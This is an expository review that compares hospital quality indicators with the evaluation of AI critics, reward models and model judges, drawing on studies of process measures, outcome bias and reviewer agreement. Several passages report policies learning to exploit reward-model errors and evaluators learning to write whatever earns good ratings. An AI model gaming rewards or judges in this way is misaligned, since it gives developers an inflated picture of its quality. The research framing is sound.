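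Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators*, counted the significant associations in earlier studies of surgery. Two US studies found one out of 21 and one out of 16, and a Dutch study of hip replacements found one out of 18. The total, three out of 55, is about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% significance level. A fourth study, which followed hospitals over several years, found two significant associations out of three.

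### Why a proven treatment can be a poor predictor

A treatment can save many lives and still explain almost none of the difference in death rates between hospitals if nearly all of them routinely use it. In the British register, 98.1% of eligible patients received aspirin at discharge, and the rates for the middle half of hospitals ranged only from 96.7% to 99.6%.

Suppose a drug reduces the risk of death after a heart attack from 10% to 7.5%, and a hospital treats 1,000 patients who could benefit.

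| Patients who receive the drug | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 50% | 87.5 |
| 94% | 76.5 |
| 98% | 75.5 |
| All | 75 |

Giving everyone the drug saves 25 lives, but a hospital that gives it to 98% of patients can expect one death fewer than a hospital that gives it to 94%. Chance alone moves the number of deaths by about eight in a typical year. If hospitals are spread evenly between 94% and 98% and are otherwise alike, compliance accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in their death rates, a correlation of −0.03. A researcher would need about 6,600 hospitals of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, and Werner and Bradlow had 3,657.

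If the same hospitals used the same drug but their compliance were spread evenly between 40% and 100%, the correlation would be about −0.45. The size of the correlation therefore depends on how much hospitals differ in using a treatment as well as on how well the treatment works.

The scores in Peterson and colleagues' study partly fit this explanation. Hospitals varied widely in how much they used glycoprotein inhibitors and clopidogrel, which were newer drugs that prevent clots.

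| Treatment | Use in lowest-scoring quarter of hospitals | Use in highest-scoring quarter | Correlation with deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin on arrival | 85% | 96% | −0.28 |
| Beta-blocker on arrival | 66% | 87% | −0.05 |
| Glycoprotein inhibitor on arrival | 17% | 50% | −0.34 |
| Aspirin at discharge | 80% | 94% | −0.27 |
| Clopidogrel at discharge | 37% | 62% | −0.36 |
| Beta-blocker at discharge | 71% | 91% | −0.01 |

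Use of the two newer drugs had the strongest correlations with deaths. Differences in how much hospitals used each drug can't fully explain this, because hospitals also differed by about 20 points in their use of beta-blockers, which had almost no correlation with deaths.

Another reason is that the measures cover only a small part of care. Seven measures of heart-attack treatment don't include how quickly nurses notice that a patient is getting worse, or how skilled the cardiologist is. Care also can't prevent most hospital deaths. The doctors who reviewed case records for Hogan and colleagues judged only 3.6% of the deaths avoidable.

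Chance hides some of the relationship as well. The median hospital in Peterson and colleagues' study contributed 139 patients. At the average death rate it would expect seven deaths, but could easily have anywhere from two to twelve. Process scores can be noisy too. The French auditors read only 60 to 80 records per hospital for each indicator, so a hospital that truly achieved 70% could score anything from about 58% to 82%. This kind of noise weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

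observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the death rates)

Reliability is the share of the variation between hospitals that isn't due to chance. If it is 0.8 for the scores and 0.4 for the death rates, a true correlation of −0.50 will appear as −0.28, and the scores will appear to explain 8% of the variation in death rates instead of 25%.

Process scores also depend on what staff write down. Shahian and colleagues mention a "check-the-box" mentality, in which staff meet the wording of a measure but not its purpose. A nurse who hands a smoker a leaflet may tick the same box as one who spends ten minutes helping a patient plan how to quit. Hospitals also get credit for prescribing drugs that some patients don't take after discharge.

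Sometimes the definition of the measure is at fault. *Hospital‐level compliance with the commission on cancer's quality of care measures* found that patients whose care met one US lung cancer measure had much worse survival. The measure counted a hospital as compliant if it did not start treatment with surgery, even if it gave no treatment. Untreated patients were 16.4% of the patients the measure covered.

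For six of the other seven cancer measures, patients whose care complied did live longer, but hospitals that complied more often did not consistently have better survival. Finney, Humphreys and colleagues (2011) explain in *Why health care process performance measures can have different relationships to outcomes* how results for patients and hospitals can differ, and even point in opposite directions. Suppose a drug cuts every patient's risk of death by a quarter. One hospital gives it to 90% of its patients, who would have a 12% risk without it, and another gives it to 60% of its patients, who would have an 8% risk. The first hospital's death rate is 9.3% and the second's is 6.8%, so the hospital that uses the drug more has the higher death rate, even though the drug helps patients equally in both. The *ecological fallacy* is assuming that what holds for hospitals also holds for their patients.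 Risk adjustment would correct this example, but only if the records showed why the first hospital's patients were at greater risk.

### Good scores as a sign of other good care

In the table of heart-attack drugs, clopidogrel at discharge has the strongest correlation with deaths in hospital, but a drug prescribed to patients who are going home can't have prevented deaths on the ward. Peterson and colleagues accepted that something other than the drug's direct effect probably explained the link. Hospitals that are quick to adopt new drugs may also have better teamwork, more specialists or clearer routines. The French result for recording patients' weight probably has a similar explanation. Weighing patients helps staff detect malnutrition, but it is unlikely to halve mortality by itself.

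Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Does hospital performance on process measures directly measure high quality care*, tested this idea on the same 3,657 hospitals. They calculated how much lower mortality should be at high-scoring hospitals if the measured treatments worked as well as they had in clinical studies. The actual differences were larger than this, even though Werner and Bradlow had reported in 2006 that they were small. They concluded that high scores also reflect good care that the measures don't cover, and that this other care generally had more effect on mortality than the measured care.

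Peterson and colleagues argued that, for policy, it matters less whether a treatment lowers mortality directly or is only a sign of a good hospital. That is reasonable for a patient choosing a hospital, but it is a poor argument for rewarding hospitals that raise their scores, because a hospital can start prescribing clopidogrel at discharge without acquiring the teamwork or specialists found at other hospitals that prescribe it.

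Medicare tried paying hospitals based on quality between 2003 and 2009. KFF Health News' *Effort To Pay Hospitals Based On Quality Didn't Cut Death Rates* reports that 252 hospitals joined a project that measured them on about three dozen indicators, paid bonuses to the best and took money from the worst. Mortality fell slightly at these hospitals, but it also fell at 3,363 others, and the two groups ended with almost the same death rate. The payments may have been too small to change care, or the measures may have covered the wrong things. Jha, who led the study, told KFF Health News that "we haven't figured out the pay part, or the performance part."

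A weak correlation across hospitals between following recommended care and having fewer deaths is therefore not a good reason to abandon a treatment that has worked in trials, and a strong correlation doesn't show that a treatment works.

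## Whether better evaluations lead to better outputs

A critic might write sounder critiques, or a reward model might give more accurate scores, without improving the outputs much. Researchers have tested critiques by how good the resulting revisions are, and reward models by how well the policies trained with them perform.

### Critiques of different quality

In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two models revise the same responses using three sets of critiques: one from each model, and one that GPT-4 had drafted and people had corrected. For five language tasks, such as translation and summarising, GPT-4 graded both the critiques and the revisions from 1 to 10, with the human-corrected critiques fixed at 8. For mathematics and programming, a program checked whether the revised answer was right.

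| Source of the critiques | Critique quality, language tasks | Revision quality, language tasks | Right after revision, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 5.63 | 5.71 / 5.54 | 7.2% / 5.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 6.85 | 5.80 / 6.32 | 10.3% / 12.5% |
| GPT-4, corrected by people | 8.00 | 7.48 / 7.11 | 50.5% / 42.3% |

The first figure in each pair is for revisions by InternLM2-20B, and the second is for revisions by Llama-2-70B. Better critiques led to better revisions in every column.

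The jump in the last column probably overstates the effect of sound criticism. GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted critiques for mathematics and code, so some of those critiques may have given the reviser the answer. This is less of a concern for the language tasks, but GPT-4 graded those revisions against reference revisions that came from the same process as the best critiques. A reviser that followed those critiques would tend to produce something close to the reference.

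A poor critique can lead to worse revisions than no critique at all. Across the models Lan and colleagues tested, an average of 14.4% of mathematics and programming answers were right after a revision without a critique, compared with 13.0% after a revision based on the model's own critique. On the language tasks, the models' own critiques helped slightly, raising the average grade from 5.16 to 5.48.

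### Critiques with deliberate errors

Critiques from different sources differ in many ways at once. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, isolated particular faults by damaging good critiques. They hired people with experience in film, games or motion graphics to criticise a model's descriptions of videos. A model rewrote each description using the critique, and the critic revised the critique until the new description was accurate, so these critiques had already passed a form of outcome validation.

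The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro introduce one kind of fault at a time. To make a critique false, it replaced a correct point with a wrong one, for example by changing the colour of a man's clothes. To make one incomplete, it deleted a necessary correction. To make one unconstructive, it removed the fix and left only the complaint, for example that the man was not wearing white.

The outcome here is how well a model performs after training on the critiques, not the quality of a single revision. The trained model had to describe new videos, pick the better of two descriptions, and write critiques. The scores for descriptions and critiques range from 0 to 100 and measure how much their wording overlaps with a human-approved reference.

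| Critiques used in training | Descriptions | Picked the better description | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, after a second person's check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, before that check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Fix removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Correction missing | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| False point added | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
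| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

The first column of scores is the most informative. The last column partly tests imitation, since a model that learns from damaged critiques will write critiques unlike the good ones. A model trained only on the finished descriptions, without critiques or preferences, scored 12.0 on its own descriptions. Making the critiques false therefore removed almost all the benefit of the extra training data, and just leaving out the fix removed most of it.

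This is good evidence that precision, recall and practical advice all matter, but weaker evidence about which matters most, because a false point and a missing fix may damage a critique by different amounts. Gemini's own critiques did poorly when it could see the video, so a capable model doesn't necessarily write useful critiques.

### Larger critics and larger revisers

Kim and colleagues found a much weaker link on WritingBench. They first replaced a small critic with a larger one, keeping the initial responses and the reviser the same. Then they replaced a small reviser with a larger one, keeping the critiques the same. A judge model rated each critique without seeing the revision, and separately rated how closely the reviser had followed the critique. The table gives the change in each score on a 10-point scale, averaged over 1,000 tasks.

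| What changed | Critique quality | How closely the reviser followed it | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger critic, same reviser** | | | |
| Qwen3 critic 8B → 32B, reviser Qwen3-4B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3 critic 8B → 32B, reviser Qwen3-8B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3 critic 8B → 32B, reviser Qwen3-32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama critic 8B → 70B, reviser Llama-3.2-3B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
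| Llama critic 8B → 70B, reviser Llama-3.1-8B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| **Larger reviser, same critiques** | | | |
| Qwen3 reviser 4B → 32B | same | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3 reviser 8B → 32B | same | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Llama reviser 3B → 70B | same | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Llama reviser 8B → 70B | same | +1.09 | +0.32 |

The judge rated the larger critics' critiques higher, but the revisions hardly improved. Larger revisers gained several times as much from identical critiques, though again there were no runs without a critique for comparison.

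The differences in critique quality were far smaller here than in the earlier experiments, which may explain why the results seem to contradict them. On average, a larger critic raised the critique quality rating by 0.21 points and the revision gain by 0.09. In CriticEval, the best critiques scored 2.37 points above the worst, and revisions improved by 1.6 to 1.8 points. The tasks and graders were different, so the two ratios can't be compared closely, but we would expect a small improvement in critiques to produce a small improvement in revisions. Hospitals present the same difficulty when nearly all of them prescribe aspirin, since such a small difference in treatment would have little effect on their outcomes. The two Llama comparisons had the largest differences in both critique quality and revision gain.

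Some good critiques also require more than the reviser can do. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and themes. The smaller critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and Qwen3-8B mostly did so. The larger critic suggested coordinated changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but Qwen3-8B adopted only scattered pieces of it, and its revision was rated 3.50 for following the critique, compared with 8.75 when it used the smaller critic's.

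Kim and colleagues call this a "reachability gap". They chose this case and three others because each showed the gap, so the cases don't indicate how common it is. The averages suggest that an ambitious critique can still help when the reviser follows only part of it. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B followed the larger critic's advice less closely, yet their revisions were, if anything, slightly better.

The judge's instructions rewarded critiques for being specific and covering the main weaknesses, which favours long lists of requests. The judge had no expert critique to compare them with, so a high rating meant that another model found the critique sound and useful. This is a weaker test than checking the critique's reasons against an expert's.

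Training a critic to earn such ratings nevertheless seems to work about as well as training it on the revisions. On the 100-point scale, the revision gain was 1.90 points with a critic trained only on the judge's ratings of its critiques, and 2.11 with one trained only on whether the revision was better. With 1,000 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Judging a reward model by its policy

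Judging reward models by the policies trained with them takes a lot of compute, because each reward model needs at least one training run, and more if the training settings have to be tuned for it.

*Best-of-N sampling* tests a reward model with less compute because it doesn't require training a policy. A fixed model writes N answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the experimenter grades the highest-scoring answer. Experimenters can reuse the same stored answers for every reward model.

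Wen, Lou and colleagues used both methods in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) to study *policy regret*, which is the quality lost by training on an imperfect reward model:

regret = quality of the policy trained on the true reward − quality of the policy trained on the reward model.

In one study, researchers used a reward model to stand in for the true reward for human preferences, which is unknown. They then made ten imperfect copies of it by reversing different shares of the preference labels used in training. More accurate reward models tended to cause less regret, but models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Accuracy was a better guide to results with best-of-N sampling than with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method.

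A reward model's accuracy predicted regret better when the accuracy test had more responses to each prompt, and worse when the test's prompts differed from those used to grade the policy. Wen and colleagues also pointed out that researchers can't tell from a poor policy whether the reward model or the training algorithm was at fault. Donabedian had made the same objection to judging doctors by their patients' outcomes.

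### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison. The benchmark's 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer among four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

One study tested 113 reward models on seven sets of tasks with best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 answers to each prompt. The answers came from the model Tulu 3 8B SFT. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers it picked, so the benchmark is a good way to choose a reward model for best-of-16 sampling.

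They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Those policies roughly matched the 60.3 average of a version of Tulu trained directly on preference data.

Part of this levelling-off may arise because the researchers reported the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) across a range of training settings. This is reasonable for a developer who will also pick the best checkpoint, but it can hide when a policy trained with a reward model improves early and then deteriorates.

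Another reason some reward models with high benchmark scores did badly was a mismatch with the policy's training. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu. It also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different distribution of prompts than the one used in PPO. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the original policy did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

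### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that accuracy cannot be enough. Accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that a reward model puts in the right order. It ignores how far apart the scores are. For training, the spread matters too, and they measure it by the *reward variance*:

reward variance = E[ (r(y) − r̄)² ].

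Here y is an answer drawn from the policy, r(y) is its score, and r̄ is the policy's average score. Answers that the policy hardly ever writes have almost no influence on this number. Their theorem says that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3).

The variance is measured at the start of training and averaged over the training prompts. If this average is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time to improve is ten times longer. This holds whether improvement is measured by true quality or by the reward model's own scores, and however accurate the reward model is.

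A small example shows how this happens. A policy writes answers A, B and C equally often, and almost never writes D, which is gibberish. Two reward models score the four answers as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Precise reward model | Coarse reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.00 | 0.3 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
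| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.19 |

In the simplest form of policy training, the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score. The precise model's average is 0.01, so its push towards A is ⅓ × 0.01 = 0.003. The coarse model's average is 0.4, so its push is ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.2, or 60 times as much. The precise model's push is weaker because nearly all of its score range separates these answers from one that the policy doesn't write. At the start of training, the policy's true quality rises 40 times as fast under the coarse model, even though that model scores gibberish above B.

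Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. With two samples per prompt, the precise model always picks the better one, and the chosen answers have an average quality of 0.72. The coarse model sometimes picks C over B, which lowers the average to 0.61. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which fits the strong correlation in RewardBench 2 between accuracy and best-of-N performance.

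The training algorithm can change the result. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a group contained A, B and C once each, the precise model's tiny differences would become advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as if it had scored them 1, 0.5 and 0. This would remove the precise model's disadvantage in this example, but with real reward models the division also magnifies small errors in the scores.

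The main experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide in this way. Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and treated a strong reward model's scores as the true ones. They compared five reward models trained on different mixtures of data with a sixth, which they made by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did.

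After one pass through the data, the increase in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These figures come from six reward models, one of which was designed to separate accuracy from variance, so they don't mean that accuracy is usually harmful. Accuracy mattered more in longer training. Policies trained on the imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and their true quality sometimes fell as they learned to exploit errors in the scores.

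High variance isn't sufficient either. When the researchers tried four publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest increase in that model's own scores, but the model was inaccurate and the policies' true quality did not rise to match. The best reward model also depended on the policy, including when the researchers used GRPO, because a reward model may separate one policy's typical answers clearly and give another's nearly equal scores. That could explain some of the mismatch in RewardBench 2, though nobody has shown that it does.

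### Errors that do no harm

A benchmark that counts every wrong ranking equally also doesn't account for which answers the policy is likely to write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which scoring errors matter. Some are harmless, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never produces, and others can even speed up learning.

Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of writing a mediocre answer worth 0.5, a 1% chance of writing an excellent one worth 1, and a 39% chance of writing a worthless one. The average score is 0.31. The push towards each answer is its probability multiplied by how far its score is above the average, which is 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.69 ≈ 0.007 for the excellent one. Training on perfectly correct scores therefore favours the mediocre answer at first, and the policy can stay stuck there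 for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01. The push towards the excellent answer rises to about 0.01, and the push towards the mediocre one becomes slightly negative.

The proofs cover a simplified policy and a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on language models. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to give more weight to errors expected to harm training. Across several model families, the adjusted measure usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than the original did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. They also found that giving credit for partly correct answers can slow training when the policy is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

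### Other correlation studies from 2026

The link between accuracy and training results is stronger in some settings. *RoboReward* (2026) tested reward models on three simulated robot tasks and found a strong positive correlation between their accuracy and how well the robots learned. It measured accuracy by how far the scores were from the correct values. Unlike a ranking test, this measure penalises a reward model for compressing its scores into too narrow a range, which may partly explain the stronger correlation.

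In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that must judge whether an answer suits a particular user. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and compared this ranking with one based on the answers the models selected or the policies trained with them. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks.

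Ma and colleagues compared only six reward models, too few to establish their claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With six models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. They tested each model on about 1,000 examples per subject, which makes its measured accuracy more certain but doesn't add more models to the comparison. The policy was also very small, with 0.5 billion parameters.

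### What accurate verdicts leave out

Most of these studies tested scores or verdicts, and many of the reward models gave no reasons, so the results can't show whether sounder reasoning by an evaluator produces better policies. They do show that testing verdicts can miss properties that matter in training, and the quality of an evaluator's reasons might be one of them.

A reviser reads the critique, so a false reason can mislead it even if the verdict is right. In ordinary training, a policy learns only from the score, so sound reasons can help it only by changing which answers score well. A judge that prefers bullet points may reach the right verdict on most benchmark pairs because the better answers happen to have more of them. Once a policy learns to add bullet points to everything, the same judge will reward poor answers.

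*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the soundness of an evaluator's reasoning matters. It compares Qwen3-14B, a general model, with RRM-32B, one specialised for judging. The two were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B more often gave unsound reasons for its correct verdicts.

| Benchmark | Correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts, RRM-32B | Of these, unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Of these, unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
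|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The rewards rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of science, programming, instruction following and general ability, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

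Comparing these two judges can't establish that their reasons caused the difference, because the judges also differ in size and training. However, Lai and colleagues also report that how often a judge got both the verdict and the reasons right predicted the policies' results better than how often it got the verdict right. They also ran a stronger test, training otherwise identical reward models with and without a reward for sound reasons. In all of these comparisons, reasons counted as sound if Gemini 3 Pro found them consistent with reference reasons that it had itself written or compiled from human comments.

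## How reliable the checkers of reasoning are

Every check of reasoning depends on a person or a model, and both make mistakes. In the R-Align comparisons, Gemini 3 Pro decided which reasons were sound. Checkers disagree, and knowing the result can change how they judge the reasoning. They also see only the written reasons, which may not be what produced the evaluator's verdict. Evaluators can learn to write whatever earns a good rating.

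### Disagreement between reviewers

The estimate that 3.6% of hospital deaths were avoidable came from doctors' judgments of case records. Hogan and colleagues gave these doctors a day's training and a structured form, and had them discuss any death that seemed at all avoidable with an expert reviewer. Two doctors reviewed each of 486 randomly chosen records so that the researchers could measure agreement. They measured it with *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

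kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The doctors' kappa was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The researchers called this level of agreement moderate.

The correction matters because two reviewers will agree most of the time when one answer is rare. Suppose two doctors each read the same 1,000 records and each call 36 deaths avoidable. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 931 records, nearly all of them deaths that both call unavoidable. With a kappa of 0.45, they agree on 962 records, but these include only 17 of the 36 deaths that each doctor calls avoidable. At the ends of the confidence interval, that 17 would be about 10 or 24.

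More reviewers help. If r is the reliability of one reviewer and k reviewers make independent errors, the reliability of their average is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If we use the kappa of 0.45 as r, the combined reliability is 0.62 for two reviewers and 0.80 for five. This fits the advice Hogan and colleagues cite, that high reliability takes at least five reviewers per record, though they could not manage that many. Disagreement matters less for a hospital's average over 100 deaths, where some of the errors cancel out, than for a single rating that has consequences, such as a meta-judge's rating of one critique when it is used as the reward for writing that critique.

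Averaging reviewers' judgements can't correct a shift in everyone's standards. The share of deaths judged avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13. Care may have improved, but Hogan and colleagues also suggested that the fall might partly reflect the reworded question, the sicker patients in the later records and a growing reluctance to criticise colleagues.

Experts disagree about writing too. When Wang and colleagues built their creative-writing test, three annotators judged each of 350 cases. The researchers removed the cases where the annotators disagreed, which left 207.

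### Panels of models

Models are cheap enough to use in panels, but their errors are often correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among model judges helped little for this reason, and it gives a formula for the effect. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the correlation between their votes is 0.5, the majority is right only 82% of the time, hardly better than one judge.

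A single model's verdicts can also be inconsistent. In the same study, the smallest judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places, and the strongest judges still changed 12% to 15%.

There is less evidence on how well models agree with experts about reasons. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had models assess whether passages from European Court of Human Rights cases were enough to explain a predicted outcome. When the models saw examples of a legal expert's explanations, their agreement with the expert mostly reached a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, which is usually described as fair. However, the paper describes these figures as unreliable because they are based on only 30 documents.

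### Asking whether a critique is sound

The simplest meta-judge is a model that reads a critique and decides whether it is sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared this method with one that gives the model a human critique of the same responses and measures how well the core points of the two critiques match. The researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect, then counted how often each method agreed with their labels.

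| Checking model | Asked directly whether the critique is sound | Compared its core points with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

With a human critique to compare against, the weakest model did as well as the strongest did without one. But the result is based on very few cases, and with sampling error alone, Gemini's true rates could be anywhere from about 60% to 84% for the direct question and 81% to 97% for the comparison. Each case also included the human critique, which may have influenced the researchers' labels and so favoured the comparison.

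GPT-4o mini's score of 27% on a yes-or-no question is worse than random guessing, which suggests that it gave one answer far more often than the other. It would score about this badly if it approved nearly everything and most of the 49 critiques were flawed.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found that kind of leniency in model judges of explanations that models gave for denied requests. An exact check tested whether changing the facts named in an explanation would have got the request allowed. Three model judges each rated 2,800 explanations of denials that had more than one reason. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Given one explanation that passed the exact check and one that failed, these ratings would rank the one that passed higher only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

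Some of the high ratings may have been deserved, because an explanation that gave only one of two reasons for a denial still gave a true reason, even though acting on it would not have helped. But the ratings were also nearly useless for telling which explanations were faithful to the actual decision (54% to 56%).

One of the judges, Luna, did far better when asked the narrower question of whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request allowed. It then ranked the right explanation higher about 97% of the time. Similarly, someone checking the pencil problem would do better to ask whether 288 − 240 is 48 than to ask whether the critique is good.

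Direct checking can also improve with training. Neither the models in the 49-case test nor the meta-verifier for mathematical proofs had an expert critique to compare with, but the meta-verifier had been trained on mathematicians' ratings, while the models had only a prompt.

### Knowing how the case turned out

A checker who knows the result of a decision may judge the reasoning by that result. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested for this *outcome bias* in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*. They asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw one version and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

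The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they made the reverse change. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave their subjects all the relevant information that the decision maker had, so a bad result was no reason to think that the doctor had missed something. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. Twenty students rated decisions like this from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). This one averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven pairs of cases,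 success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

Each student rated both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. It was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

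Professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Plaum, Visser and colleagues gave 191 Dutch doctors four emergency cases and randomly told them of a good outcome, a bad outcome or none (*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 2024). For three of the cases, the table gives the share of doctors who rated the care adequate.

| Case, with the quality of care intended by the designers | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
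|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Good care looked inadequate to reviewers when the outcome was bad, and the share who accepted poor care tripled when the outcome was good. In the fourth case, a headache that received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference to their judgments.

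The bias may also depend on the question people are asked. In *Investigators are human too*, people rated staff as more responsible for an incident when the patient died than when there was little or no harm (3.25 against 2.99), but their ratings of how avoidable the incident was did not change.

### Why checkers should not see the outcome

Outcome bias can make a reasoning check appear to predict outcomes when it doesn't. Suppose 200 patients with abdominal pain receive identical care, and by luck half do well and half do badly. If reviewers know the outcomes and respond as the Dutch doctors did, they will approve the care of 88 patients who did well and 44 who did badly. Two-thirds of the approved cases will have a good outcome, compared with 18% of the rejected ones (12 of 68). An analyst would conclude that good care leads to good outcomes, although the care was identical.

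The same mistake could affect a study of whether sound critiques lead to better revisions. If the meta-judge can see that a revision succeeded, it may rate the critique more highly for that reason, and the two methods will seem to confirm each other. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related bias, in which a model judging an answer may overlook a broken step in the reasoning because the final result is correct.

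AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, advises that reviewers classifying diagnostic mistakes should not learn the patient's outcome. This is hard when the notes they have to read include the outcome. Pitches and colleagues found that most studies using visiting reviewers hid the hospital's death rate from them, but noted that hiding outcomes is much harder when reviewers work from patients' case notes.

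When the critic is an AI, the experimenter can easily leave the revised response and its score out of the meta-judge's prompt, as Kim and colleagues did when a model rated critiques on WritingBench. They can also remove the critic's verdict, so that the meta-judge doesn't give a critique credit just for reaching the right conclusion. A reference solution is harder to leave out, because the meta-judge may need it to check whether a reason is true.

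### Written reasons and the cause of a verdict

Even a perfect check of the written reasons might not reveal what produced the verdict. Donabedian raised the same problem with clinical records, asking whether an assessor who relies on them is "rating the record or the care provided". A good doctor may keep poor notes, and the notes can also be wrong. At one hospital, the pathologist had reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60% to 65% of samples, but a re-examination found it in 5% to 8%.

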